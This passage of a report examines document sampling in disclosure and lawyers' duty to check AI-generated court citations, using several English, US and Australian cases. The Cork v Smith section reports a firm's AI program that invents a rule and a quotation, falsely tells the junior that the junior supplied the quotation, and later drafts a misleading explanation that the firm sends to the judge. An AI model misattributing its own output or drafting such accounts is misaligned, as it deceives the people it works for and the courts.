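A newer version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. As ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes it, the software keeps showing reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents and updates the scores as they make decisions. Review stops when few new relevant documents turn up. The lawyers then run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents that nobody has opened and count the relevant ones.

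With continuous active learning, a person has normally read every document the party hands over, apart from some attachments. Sampling replaces reading only for the discarded documents. With predictive coding, a party could also hand over documents that only the software has classified.

Matthews saw an advantage in applying one senior lawyer's approach to the whole collection instead of relying on dozens or hundreds of junior reviewers. But the software will apply that lawyer's mistakes just as consistently. If a later round exposes an error in the original sample, every classification that depended on it needs reassessing.

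### Grossman and Cormack's comparison with exhaustive review

Grossman and Cormack tested many lawyers' assumption that no method was better than having a person read every document. They used data from an exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2009. The exercise used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, and eleven teams took part. Grossman and Cormack analysed five requests, one handled by H5, a legal search company, and four by the University of Waterloo.

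For the comparison, law students or professional reviewers read a stratified sample of about 7,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack used the reviewers' decisions to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. The teams could appeal any decision to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision.

| Subject of request | Manual reviewers | Recall: assisted / manual | Precision: assisted / manual |
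|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Law students | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | Law students | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% |
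| Average | | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% |

The two assisted teams read 1.9% of the collection on average, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% depending on the request. The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant and came entirely from two requests on which the professional reviewers did badly.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professionals had missed. They attributed 65% of the misses to plain error, such as missing an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11am. They attributed another 31% to misreading the guidelines and considered only 4% debatable. This was their own assessment, but it suggests that most of the missed documents were not borderline.

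The study has several weaknesses. Cormack took part in the Waterloo entry, and he and Grossman chose the two teams knowing that they had done best on these requests. They corrected their statistics for having eleven teams to choose from, which accounts for luck but doesn't show that a typical team would do as well. Everyone involved also knew the Enron story well. The teams had weeks to work and could consult the senior lawyer who later settled the appeals, while the manual reviewers made only a first pass, to which a law firm might have added a second level of review. Grossman and Cormack reply that the manual reviewers had more detailed written guidance, and that errors nobody appealed mostly favoured the manual side.

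So the study showed that skilled people with good software could do at least as well as ordinary first-pass reviewers while reading far less, but not that every product would achieve this. The organisers' report, which CloudNine quotes, found that several participants in the same series of exercises between 2008 and 2011 achieved recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure. All of this evidence concerns the software and reviewers of more than a decade ago.

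### How courts came to accept it

The first prominent approval came in February 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination case in New York with more than three million documents. The parties agreed to use the software but disagreed about how. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck called it a "myth" that manual review is the gold standard. He still limited the method to appropriate cases and wanted courts to examine the whole process, including the people in it. A district judge upheld his decision that April, but the standard of review required him to defer to Peck unless Peck was clearly wrong.

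In March 2015 another New York decision, *Rio Tinto v Vale*, described it as "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents. HSF Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016) quotes the passage and predicts that *Pyrrho* will be a similar turning point for England. The Irish High Court had already approved the method in 2015 without the parties' agreement, provided the process was transparent enough.

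In *Pyrrho* the parties did agree to use the software. Estimates of its cost ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees, in a dispute worth tens of millions of pounds. Matthews found the cost proportionate. The trial was also more than a year away, which left time to try another method if the software didn't work well.

The evidence on accuracy in these cases overlapped a good deal. Peck had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's article. The Irish judge quoted the averages in the table above and a range for manual recall from elsewhere in the same article, as though they came from two separate studies. Matthews then cited the American and Irish cases as evidence that the software was no less accurate than people. The courts would probably have approved the software on weaker evidence, though. The Irish judge pointed out that even if it was only as good as manual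 review, it would still be quicker and cheaper.

### Who answers for the unread documents

A party can make a reasonable search and still miss an important document. Courts have not set a minimum recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds). In litigation against Uber in 2024, for example, a court required the parties to disclose recall but declined to set a percentage. Ahmadia and colleagues complain that courts rarely explain what a successful search looks like.

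In the American system, a named lawyer certifies a response and is responsible for the inquiry behind it, including the decision to leave documents unread. RICS's exception for high-volume work, by contrast, does not require a named surveyor. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* objected that the software would let lawyers certify a search as complete when it was not, but Peck thought the concern unfounded. Courts are stricter about the citations in a lawyer's own filings, which they expect the lawyer to check one by one.

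A poor search can be expensive. Matthews quotes an earlier judge's account of *Digicel v Cable and Wireless*, in which the court ordered the defendants to repeat their electronic search at an extra cost of about £2 million. But the other side must first notice an omission, such as a gap in someone's emails or a missing attachment that a message refers to. ACEDS expects AI to make such omissions easier to find.

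Lawyers can also release too much, including privileged documents. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that discovers this can notify the recipient, who must return, destroy or set aside the document and cannot use it until the court settles any dispute. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 preserves the privilege if the release was accidental and the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A federal judge can also order in advance that releasing documents in the case will not waive privilege. In England, someone who inspects a privileged document that the other side released by mistake needs the court's permission to use it.

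These protections make it safer to review documents quickly, but the recipient cannot forget what they have read. A careless party can also lose the privilege. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2010 case in which a party had handed over at least 30% too many documents, and the court counted this against its claim to privilege.

### Testing the discarded documents

Suppose a party has found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 unread. Its lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 of the discarded documents and find six relevant ones. The rate in the sample is 6/1,500, or 0.4%, so the best estimate of the number missed is

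0.004 × 100,000 = 400

and the estimated recall is

4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 400) = 91%

The sample contained only six relevant documents, and another might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% range for the rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or about 147 to 868 missed documents, so recall could be from about 82% to 96%. To halve this uncertainty, the lawyers would have to read four times as many discarded documents. If they had read 6,000 and found 24 relevant ones, the best estimate would be the same, but the range for recall would narrow to between 87% and 94%.

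A low rate of relevant documents among those discarded does not guarantee good recall. If the party had found only 400 relevant documents and the sample had come out the same, recall would be 50%. The lawyers should also look at what the six documents contain, because recall counts all relevant documents equally, while one email in which a director admits the fraud matters more than six copies of a routine notice.

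### Mistakes the sample cannot catch

The calculation above assumes that the reviewers were right about all 4,000 documents they marked relevant. It also leaves out any relevant documents that they read and wrongly marked irrelevant, since those are not in the discarded pile.

Suppose the reviewers also read 6,000 documents and marked them irrelevant, but 10% of these were relevant, and 10% of the 4,000 they marked relevant were irrelevant. The party has then found 3,600 relevant documents and missed 600 that its reviewers read and about 400 that nobody read. Its recall is 3,600/4,600, or 78%, which is below the bottom of the 95% range. That range allows only for sampling risk, not for the reviewers' mistakes.

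In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study in which this happened on a larger scale. Contract reviewers used continuous active learning to search 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Their test of the discarded documents suggested 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions, and by his judgement recall was only 64%. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the test was well established and that the team had used it correctly.

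According to Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, the software passed the reviewers 97% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, but the reviewers then rejected about a third of those. The contract reviewers later also read the 10,595 documents that the software had discarded, which added very little. Judged against the expert, exhaustive review would have had a recall of about 66% and a precision of about 39%.

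The remedy is to sample the documents that people have read as well as those they have not. In a 2018 antitrust case about broiler chickens, Grossman, a court-appointed special master, ordered samples of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unread. In April 2025 the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation ordered the same kind of test after a defendant proposed sampling only the unread documents. She was reluctant to override a party's choice of method, but found the proposal too likely to give an unreliable figure.

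ACEDS also cites a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and others in which the narrower test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In one, the narrower test gave 94% and the fuller test gave 65%. The ACEDS article is by an adviser to plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the Redgrave result came from a firm with no such interest.

Lawyers could instead draw one simple random sample from the whole collection, as Redgrave's expert did. This works only if relevant documents are fairly common. About 7% of the Redgrave collection was relevant, so a sample of 1,000 contained 73 relevant documents. In the 2009 exercise, the typical figure was 0.6%. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain about six relevant documents, far too few for a useful estimate of recall.

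### Language models

For the first step, lawyers using generative AI instead write instructions on what counts as relevant, much as they would for human reviewers, and a language model applies them to each document. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study, tried this with GPT-4 in a live legal matter. Redgrave's 2026 study compared a newer tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with the contract reviewers.

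The requests were hard because a document had to be about selling opioids and also contain evidence of compliance with federal rules, or of violating or recklessly disregarding them. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports recall of 88% for the AI and 64% for the contract team, and precision of 29% for the AI and 39% for the team. Keeling helped lead Redgrave's study, and his summary appears on Relativity's own website. The AI workflow took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the 24-person team. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), which describes the company's role in supplying the team, reports that the reviewers did not know they were in a study.

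Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, published in October 2026, disputes the headline comparison. A document counted as found by the contract team only if the software selected it and a reviewer agreed, but the AI's selections counted without anyone's agreement. Recall would be 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the AI if both methods' selections needed a reviewer's agreement, and 97% and 88% respectively if neither's did.

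The second pair of figures is less impressive for active learning than it looks, because the software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Roughly nine in ten of those were irrelevant, and Cormack and Grossman accept that handing them all over would probably be disproportionate. Their better alternative, a form of active learning that learns from only 2,000 reviewer decisions, roughly matched the AI. At the contract team's pace, those decisions would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours. Cormack and Grossman helped develop this method, so they have a stake in the result too. All these figures depend on one case and on 73 relevant documents. The study shows fairly clearly that people can spend far fewer hours on review without finding fewer documents, but it is much weaker evidence that language models find more than older software can.

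The study also tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning would change an expert's decisions. He looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant, and changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling treats these changes as corrections of things the expert had missed. Cameron thinks they may reflect automation bias, since no second expert checked whether the AI was right or only persuasive. The expert stood by his other 135 decisions, so he did not simply accept whatever the AI told him. But he was not shown the AI's arguments against documents he had marked relevant, and the experiment cannot settle which explanation is right.

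*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and language models on a task from a neighbouring field, picking out research papers for a review. It found little difference between them. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 all found between 82% and 83% of the eligible papers and kept 42% to 45% of the total for closer reading. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57%. These recall figures cover only papers that someone had already put forward for full reading, so all the methods may have missed others. Figalová and colleagues recommend human supervision rather than letting a model exclude papers by itself.

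Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported in January 2026 that no US authority had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents to hand over. A party that uses it still has to show that its search was reasonable, and the most direct evidence would be a blind sample of both the documents the AI selected and those it rejected.

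## Court filings: checking every citation

Courts let lawyers leave most of a client's documents unread, but they expect lawyers to check every authority they cite. An authority is a statute, rule or earlier judgment that a lawyer relies on to show what the law is. Language models sometimes invent authorities, and lawyers in several countries have cited invented ones in court. English courts have responded by treating exhaustive review of citations as a professional duty, and some tribunals now ask for written confirmation that someone has checked them.

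### How a language model invents an authority

A language model generates text by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data. Legal citations follow strong patterns. A modern English one has the parties' names, a year, a court abbreviation and a number. A model can produce a citation in this form whether or not the case exists, and add a plausible summary in the style of a judgment. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court decision that later judges have followed, Dame Victoria Sharp warned that AI tools may also attribute invented quotations to genuine sources.

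A model can also name a real case and describe it wrongly. *AI at the tax tribunal*, an article from ICAS, a Scottish accountancy body, quotes an explanation from an earlier tax appeal: an AI tool may lack access to the authorities it needs and then use the names of irrelevant cases it can access.

One false citation can do a lot of damage because judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions and depend on lawyers to describe them accurately. If nobody notices the mistake, the judge may make an order that the law does not allow.

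Sampling works badly for court filings because it corrects few errors directly. An estimate that 95% of the citations are sound doesn't help a judge, since a single false one may decide the case. Most filings also have few enough citations for someone to check them all.

### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

In *Ayinde*, a man took the London Borough of Haringey to court for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates, so anyone who searched for the number alone would have had to compare the names or open the judgment to notice the problem. The barrister also wrote that the law required the council to provide accommodation, when the Housing Act only allows it to.

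The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases the barrister had cited. She did not produce them. A month later the law centre that had instructed her sent a reply she had drafted, calling the errors "cosmetic" and declining to explain them. Mr Justice Ritchie found this conduct improper and unreasonable. He ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and required a referral to their regulators. He could not determine whether the barrister had used AI. She denied using it for research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

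The barrister, who was still in training, said that nobody had checked her written work, although her chambers disputed her account of her supervision. The law centre, a charity with few staff and many cases, did not routinely check the authorities that barristers cited. Its chief executive has since told colleagues to check all of them.

The court heard *Ayinde* together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for damages over a financing agreement. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, summarises the latter case as a lay person using ChatGPT and lawyers following blindly. The witness statements of the client and his solicitor cited numerous authorities, many of which appeared to be fictitious or to lack the passages quoted from them. The solicitor had relied on the client's legal research.

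The High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. Official databases of legislation and judgments count as authoritative, as do those of reputable legal publishers. The duty also binds a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as a lawyer is responsible for a trainee's work. It therefore applies to the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* and to a partner who signs a junior's draft.

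The court based this on duties that already existed. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and must work competently. Solicitors have similar duties, and remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. A lawyer who puts false citations before a court will probably be referred to their regulator, and may have to pay the other side's wasted costs. Public criticism alone will rarely be enough. A lawyer can be held in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, only if they knew that the material was false or did not honestly believe it to be true.

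The court also wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers comply. It said the profession can expect questions in later hearings of this kind about whether those leaders have done so.

### *Cork v Smith*

Eleven months later, a similar failure came to light at the international law firm Pinsent Masons. The High Court's judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) is unusually informative because the firm handed over 59 pages of a junior solicitor's exchanges with its AI program.

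In a routine application, an insolvency practitioner who was changing firms asked the court to transfer his cases to someone else. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his past work. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to order this for company liquidations. On 30 March 2026 the firm replied that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules contained an express power, and set out the text.

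The judge was surprised, since he knew that part of the rules and had never seen such a power. He looked up rule 12.37(5) on the government's legislation website and found that it deals with who may make an application. He then searched the rules for phrases from the letter and found none.

The program first suggested rule 12.39, which is about inspecting court files. When the junior asked about rule 12.37, it produced the invented power. When asked for the exact words, it generated a complete provision in the style of a real rule, followed by a warning that the wording might be inaccurate and advice to check it on the legislation website.

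The junior did not tell either supervisor that AI was involved. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed the junior had now found one. The partner accepted the text without opening the rule and replied that the documents looked "good to go". Because he had already approved the letter, the senior associate gave it only a cursory review and did not open the rule either.

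After they had approved the letter, the junior asked the program again what the rule said. It repeated the invented text and again recommended checking it. When the junior asked where the quotation came from, the program wrongly replied that the junior had supplied it. Its last message before the letter went out recommended spending "the few minutes" needed to verify the text. Nine minutes later the junior sent the letter with the quotation marks removed but the words "provides as follows" still in place.

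When asked the question again, the program repeated its earlier answer, so asking again was not an independent check. It did much better once it had the source. After the judge challenged the quotation, the junior pasted in the full text of the real rule, and the program correctly replied that the quoted words were not there. It then drafted a letter admitting this.

The firm did not send that draft. The senior associate thought the quotation was a badly presented summary of the junior's research, and wanted the letter to explain it that way. The junior pasted the associate's comments into the program, which wrote an explanation of how the supposed summary came about. In its second letter, the firm therefore told the judge that the passage was a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions, but the junior had done no such reasoning. The judge thought that if the firm had given the true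 reason and apologised, he might have required only that it cover its clients' costs.

The judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The firm had already referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge accepted that the two supervisors had not meant to mislead him. The junior's conduct troubled him more, but he thought it might be a serious lack of care. He considered contempt proceedings disproportionate. He made no final findings of fact, and the junior had not given evidence.

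Pinsent Masons already had an AI policy that would have prevented this if followed. Staff had to fact-check every output, and an appropriately qualified person had to check client work. But two experienced solicitors gave at least the quotation what amounted to a nominal review. The judge also pointed out that applications like this one are unopposed, so no other lawyer was there to find the mistake. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor found the errors, but this one was caught only because the judge happened to know the rules well.

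### *Elden v HMRC*

In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), HMRC, the UK tax authority, wanted the First-tier Tribunal to throw out a taxpayer's appeal over missed deadlines. The taxpayer's accountants prepared a skeleton argument, a written outline of his case, which summarised five earlier decisions that supposedly showed the tribunal should be reluctant to do this. The five cases were real, so searching for their names would not have been enough to check the citations.

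Judge Allatt tested three of the summaries by reading the cases. According to the skeleton argument, HMRC had tried in *Hok* to have an appeal thrown out for procedural failings. The case is actually about penalties for late payroll returns, as a list of keywords on its first page shows. *Atlantic Electronics* concerns extra witness evidence in a VAT fraud case, and *Leeds City Council* concerns a claim for costs that HMRC submitted four working days late. The judge read the last two from beginning to end, 20 pages in all.

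The judge was confident that no competent human could have summarised *Hok* in that way. She found that the accountants had used AI and had not checked the results carefully enough, which she described as professional incompetence. They had at first neither confirmed nor denied using AI. After seeing her draft decision, they admitted using it but maintained that the summaries were accurate. They eventually withdrew the summaries of *Hok* and *Atlantic Electronics*, saying an editor working in a hurry had put the wrong case names on the text. The judge did not find this explanation fully coherent.

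The appeal survived, partly because the taxpayer had promised to meet future deadlines. But the judge set conditions for the skeleton argument at the main hearing:

- The full judgment in every cited case must accompany it.
- Every reference to a case must use direct quotations, with paragraph numbers where the judgment has them.
- It must briefly explain what each case is about and why it is relevant.
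- The taxpayer must sign a statement that he wrote it all himself and personally checked each factual statement, case summary and reference. If other people contributed, each of them must sign a statement of which facts and summaries they checked.

The quotations and paragraph numbers may be the most useful of these conditions. They let the tribunal or HMRC check a reference in a minute or two, whereas someone may have to read a whole case to show that it doesn't support a loose summary. The signed statements also link each check to a named person. However, these conditions apply to only one appeal, and a signature does not prove that anyone read the case.

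Another tribunal now routinely requires a shorter version of the statement. The immigration law website EIN reports that the Upper Tribunal has changed its claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies. According to the copy of the decision on Derecho Artificial (2026), legal representatives must now confirm that every authority they cite exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the proposition of law for which they cite it. The tribunal intends to amend other forms in the same way.

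Under the same decision, a supervisor who fails to catch a junior's false citations is probably more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (2026) adds that in *Munir*, the tribunal's immigration chamber warned that poor supervision of AI use will probably lead to a referral to the solicitors' regulator.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

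The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, took a more flexible approach in Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The association asks for an "appropriate degree of independent verification", which depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may do less checking when they use a tool designed for legal work or one they know well from experience.

For court filings, the ABA differs little from the English approach, because it also expects lawyers to review citations before submitting them. The flexibility of the ABA's approach matters more for work that no judge will see, such as a first look at an unfamiliar question or a summary for a colleague.

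The main objection to this allowance is that specialised tools make mistakes too. In 2024, researchers at Stanford reported that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of their test questions. Vendors have changed their products substantially since, so these figures are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now. But the objection holds even at much lower error rates. If a lawyer relies on ten answers and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is false is nearly 10% with a tool that gets 1% of answers wrong, and 84% with a tool that gets 17% wrong.

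A test score describes a tool's performance on a particular set of questions, while the ABA lets lawyers consider the task at hand when deciding how much to check. A specialist may recognise a wrong answer immediately, and a mistake in an internal note may do no harm. In such cases, checking everything to the standard of a court filing would waste time the lawyer could spend on riskier work.

This is reasonable for internal work, but *Cork* suggests that familiarity is a weak safeguard. The senior associate knew the subject well enough to doubt that the power existed, but believed the quotation anyway. The program was also one the firm had chosen to pilot, not a free chatbot the junior had found online. A lawyer's good experience with a tool is informative only if they checked its earlier answers, because someone who has used it fifty times without opening a source could have missed errors.

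Public databases of hallucination cases cannot supply the missing error rate. They show that the problem keeps recurring, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, and one database entry may involve a single false citation or dozens. The count could rise because AI tools are making more mistakes, more people are using them, or judges and opponents are checking more carefully.

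Such counts can miss cases like one involving the barrister in *Ayinde*. She told the High Court about a second case, in which another barrister stood in for her and found that her documents cited cases that did not exist. The county court judge accepted assurances from the *Ayinde* barrister and her head of chambers, and did not refer her to the regulator. Few people would have heard of this second case without the proceedings in *Ayinde*.

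### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Whether an AI tool saves time for a lawyer who has to check everything it produces depends on which checks the lawyer does, because some take much longer than others.

| Question | How the lawyer checks | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Look up its name and number together | The five cases in *Ayinde* |
| Does it say what the filing claims? | Read the passage, and enough of the rest to understand it | The rule in *Cork* and the summaries in *Elden* |
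| Is anything important missing? | Search again without relying on the AI's list | None of the errors in these cases |

The first check takes about a minute, and software connected to a reliable database could do much of it. The second meant reading one sentence of a rule in *Cork*, but it can take an hour for a long judgment. The third takes longest because the lawyer has no particular document to look at.

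In a hypothetical example, a lawyer needs 20 cases for a filing. Without AI, finding them takes six hours and reading the relevant parts takes 15 minutes per case, for a total of 11 hours. With AI, the lawyer gets a list in 30 minutes, then spends 20 minutes confirming that the cases exist, five hours reading the relevant parts and two hours searching for anything the list left out. The total is 7 hours 50 minutes, so the lawyer saves 3 hours 10 minutes even after checking everything.

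Mistakes in the list reduce the time saved. A lawyer can discard an invented case after a minute, then needs 18 minutes on average to find another by hand. Replacing a real but irrelevant case adds 33 minutes, because the lawyer has to read it to discover that it is irrelevant: 18 minutes to find another case and 15 to read that one too. Six irrelevant cases out of 20 would wipe out the saving, as would 11 invented ones. An AI tool that stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones could therefore still take a lot of time to use properly.

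Most of the checking time in this example is spent reading, which a careful lawyer would do anyway. A lawyer who cites 20 unread cases has not met the professional standard, with or without AI. Unchecked AI work, which takes only 30 minutes here, is therefore the wrong comparison for checked AI work, although it gives the strongest case that verification cancels the gain. The case is also fairly strong for small tasks. If a lawyer needs the text of one rule, opening it is quicker than asking an AI tool and then opening the rule to check.

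Skipping the checks also moves the work to other people, who usually need longer to do it. In *Ayinde* the council's lawyers searched for the five cases and instructed a barrister to help. In *Elden* the judge read whole judgments and then spent weeks corresponding with the accountants. In *Cork* the junior could have avoided a court hearing by checking the citations on a free website.

None of the new written confirmations covers omissions. A lawyer could accurately confirm that three cases exist and support the argument without knowing about a fourth that contradicts it. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of, but not about cases they have never come across. They must still do competent research, though it is hard to specify in a form how much searching is enough.

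## Shared checking and who is accountable

In April 2025, two American law firms acting for the same client filed a ten-page brief with invented citations. Three of the lawyers later explained under oath that they had not checked the citations because each believed someone else had done so or would before the brief was filed. In England, the duty to verify citations extends to research that a lawyer receives from a colleague. This makes every lawyer on a team responsible, but doesn't establish which of them should look up the cases.

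### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jackie Lacey sued State Farm, an insurer, over its handling of a claim. State Farm withheld some internal notes as privileged, and the court appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to deal with that dispute. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for a further brief. His sanctions order, filed in the Central District of California (2025), includes the lawyers' sworn statements, so readers can trace the citations from one person to the next.

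On 9 April, a partner at Ellis George, one of Lacey's two law firms, emailed an outline to K&L Gates, the other. He did not mention that he had used three AI tools for the research, two of them designed for lawyers. At the time he was preparing for a trial due to start on 14 April, the day he would also file the brief. His firm later pointed out that he had described his notes as "not intended to be a guide".

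An associate at K&L Gates wrote a draft from the outline. He also found cases on Westlaw, a legal database, and checked that each one supported his point, but he did not check the cases from the outline. A K&L Gates partner read the draft on 12 April and made general comments. The next day the Ellis George partner told the others that his firm would take responsibility for finalising and filing the brief, which was filed on 14 April with his signature.

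| Lawyer | What he did with the outline's citations | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Gathered them with AI, sent them on and signed the brief | Someone had checked the citations before filing |
| K&L Gates associate | Put them in the draft | The citations had already been through a check |
| K&L Gates partner | Read the draft without checking each citation | Finalising the brief would include a check |

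About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The brief had persuaded Wilner, "or at least intrigued" him, so he looked up some of the decisions to learn more. He could not find one of the cases, or a long quotation that the brief attributed to another. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m., and two hours later they filed a new version that removed those two mistakes but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors.

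Wilner had looked up only some of the authorities, and two of those had failed. Like a bad sample of valuations, that was a strong reason to check the rest, but the K&L Gates partner had thought the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had spotted.

Wilner concluded that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He blamed the Ellis George partner for passing on AI research without telling his colleagues, and the K&L Gates lawyers for not checking it. He thought the incomplete correction was perhaps worst of all. K&L Gates argued that it had no reason to doubt a trusted co-counsel and had neither signed nor filed the brief. It also blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had been trained, but this did not help when the citations arrived by email from another firm.

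He ordered the two firms to pay the defence $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could recover the whole sum from either. He also struck out Lacey's briefs and refused her any further documents in the privilege dispute, although he accepted that she was not at fault. He called the affair a "collective debacle", but he accepted the lawyers' apologies and did not penalise any of them individually.

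### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine a system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. In August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found serious errors in the report. According to correspondence the department has released, the report apparently cited two books and an article that did not exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article.

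Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the bad references without telling it that AI had caused them, and it asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of the fee. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 on a contract originally valued at about A$440,000.

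In a letter of apology that October, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The invented references are therefore evidence that a large firm can fail to carry out its own checks, but they don't show how many errors those checks would have caught.

To correct the report, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review, which fixed the references and the summary of the court case. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the new version in October 2025, but its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026. The page does not list the later corrections, so they may have been trivial.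 Still, the review did not find everything that needed correcting, even though the firm's reputation was at stake.

### When a second checker helps

Several people handled the brief in *Lacey*, but nobody checked all of it, so the case does not show that a second check is useless. Someone outside the team that made the errors found them by trying to look up the sources, as also happened in *Ayinde* and *Cork*. These examples exaggerate the value of outsiders, however, because courts rarely hear about an invented case that a colleague removes before filing.

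In theory, two checkers should catch many more errors than one. If each notices a share d of the errors, and they miss errors independently of each other, then together they catch

1 − (1 − d)²

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if they missed errors independently. But sharing the task may lower each reviewer's rate, and the two may tend to miss the same errors. The table uses invented rates to show how much difference these effects make.

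| Who checks | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| One person, noticing 70% | 70% |
| Two people, each still noticing 70% | 91% |
| Two people, each noticing 50% because they share the task | 75% |
| Two people, each noticing 45% | about 70% |
| Two people, each noticing 30% | 51% |
| Two people, where the second notices only a tenth of what the first missed | 73% |

Each person's detection rate would have to fall from 70% to about 45% before the pair did worse than one person working alone. On this comparison, a second checker is still useful even if people make noticeably less effort when they share a task.

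But a second checker also takes time, which the organisation could have given to the first. In the worked example at the start, a reviewer noticed 70% of errors after ten minutes on an output and 90% after 20 minutes. Two people spending ten minutes each would catch 91%. If sharing lowered each person's rate from 70% to below about 68%, one person with twice the time would do better. The figures are made up, but any organisation considering a second reviewer should make this comparison.

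Independence may matter even more than effort. In *Lacey*, everyone who received the outline had the same reason to trust it, the reputation of the partner who sent it. The associate had once worked at that partner's firm. Another lawyer who trusted the partner would probably have made no difference. Wilner had no such reason to rely on the citations, so he looked them up.

The rule for handling disagreements between two checkers also matters. If either can stop an output, adding a second checker can only increase the number of errors caught, although it may also produce more false alarms. If both must object to stop an output, a careless second checker can let through an error that a careful first one caught. Redgrave's document review had a similar problem, because reviewers often rejected relevant documents that the software had found.

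To measure how much less effort people make when they share a task, a researcher would need to give them the same task alone and with a partner. *Lacey* happens to provide a rough version of this comparison. While working on a single brief in one week, an associate verified the cases he had found himself but not the ones he thought somebody else had checked. This fits the idea that people check less when they expect others to do it. But he also already had his own cases open, so the outline's cases would have taken more work to verify. His account may also be self-serving, because he gave it to a judge who was considering sanctions, although Wilner saw no reason to doubt him.

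The case also suggests that people check more carefully when they know they must answer for the result. On 15 April Wilner ordered one of the two partners to review every citation personally and swear to the accuracy of the brief or report any further problems. By 18 April both partners and the associate had done a full check. Their statements list ten citations that needed changes, including a second non-existent case that Wilner had not mentioned in his order. Some of the others only had wrong page numbers.

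The lawyers now expected to swear to the result, but other things had changed too. They knew the brief contained errors, and the filing deadline had passed. The three checks were also not independent, since the lists are almost identical and the Ellis George partner stated that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. The episode does show that these lawyers could find the errors once they opened the cases.

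### Does sharing weaken accountability?

People who worry about shared checking often have an argument like this in mind:

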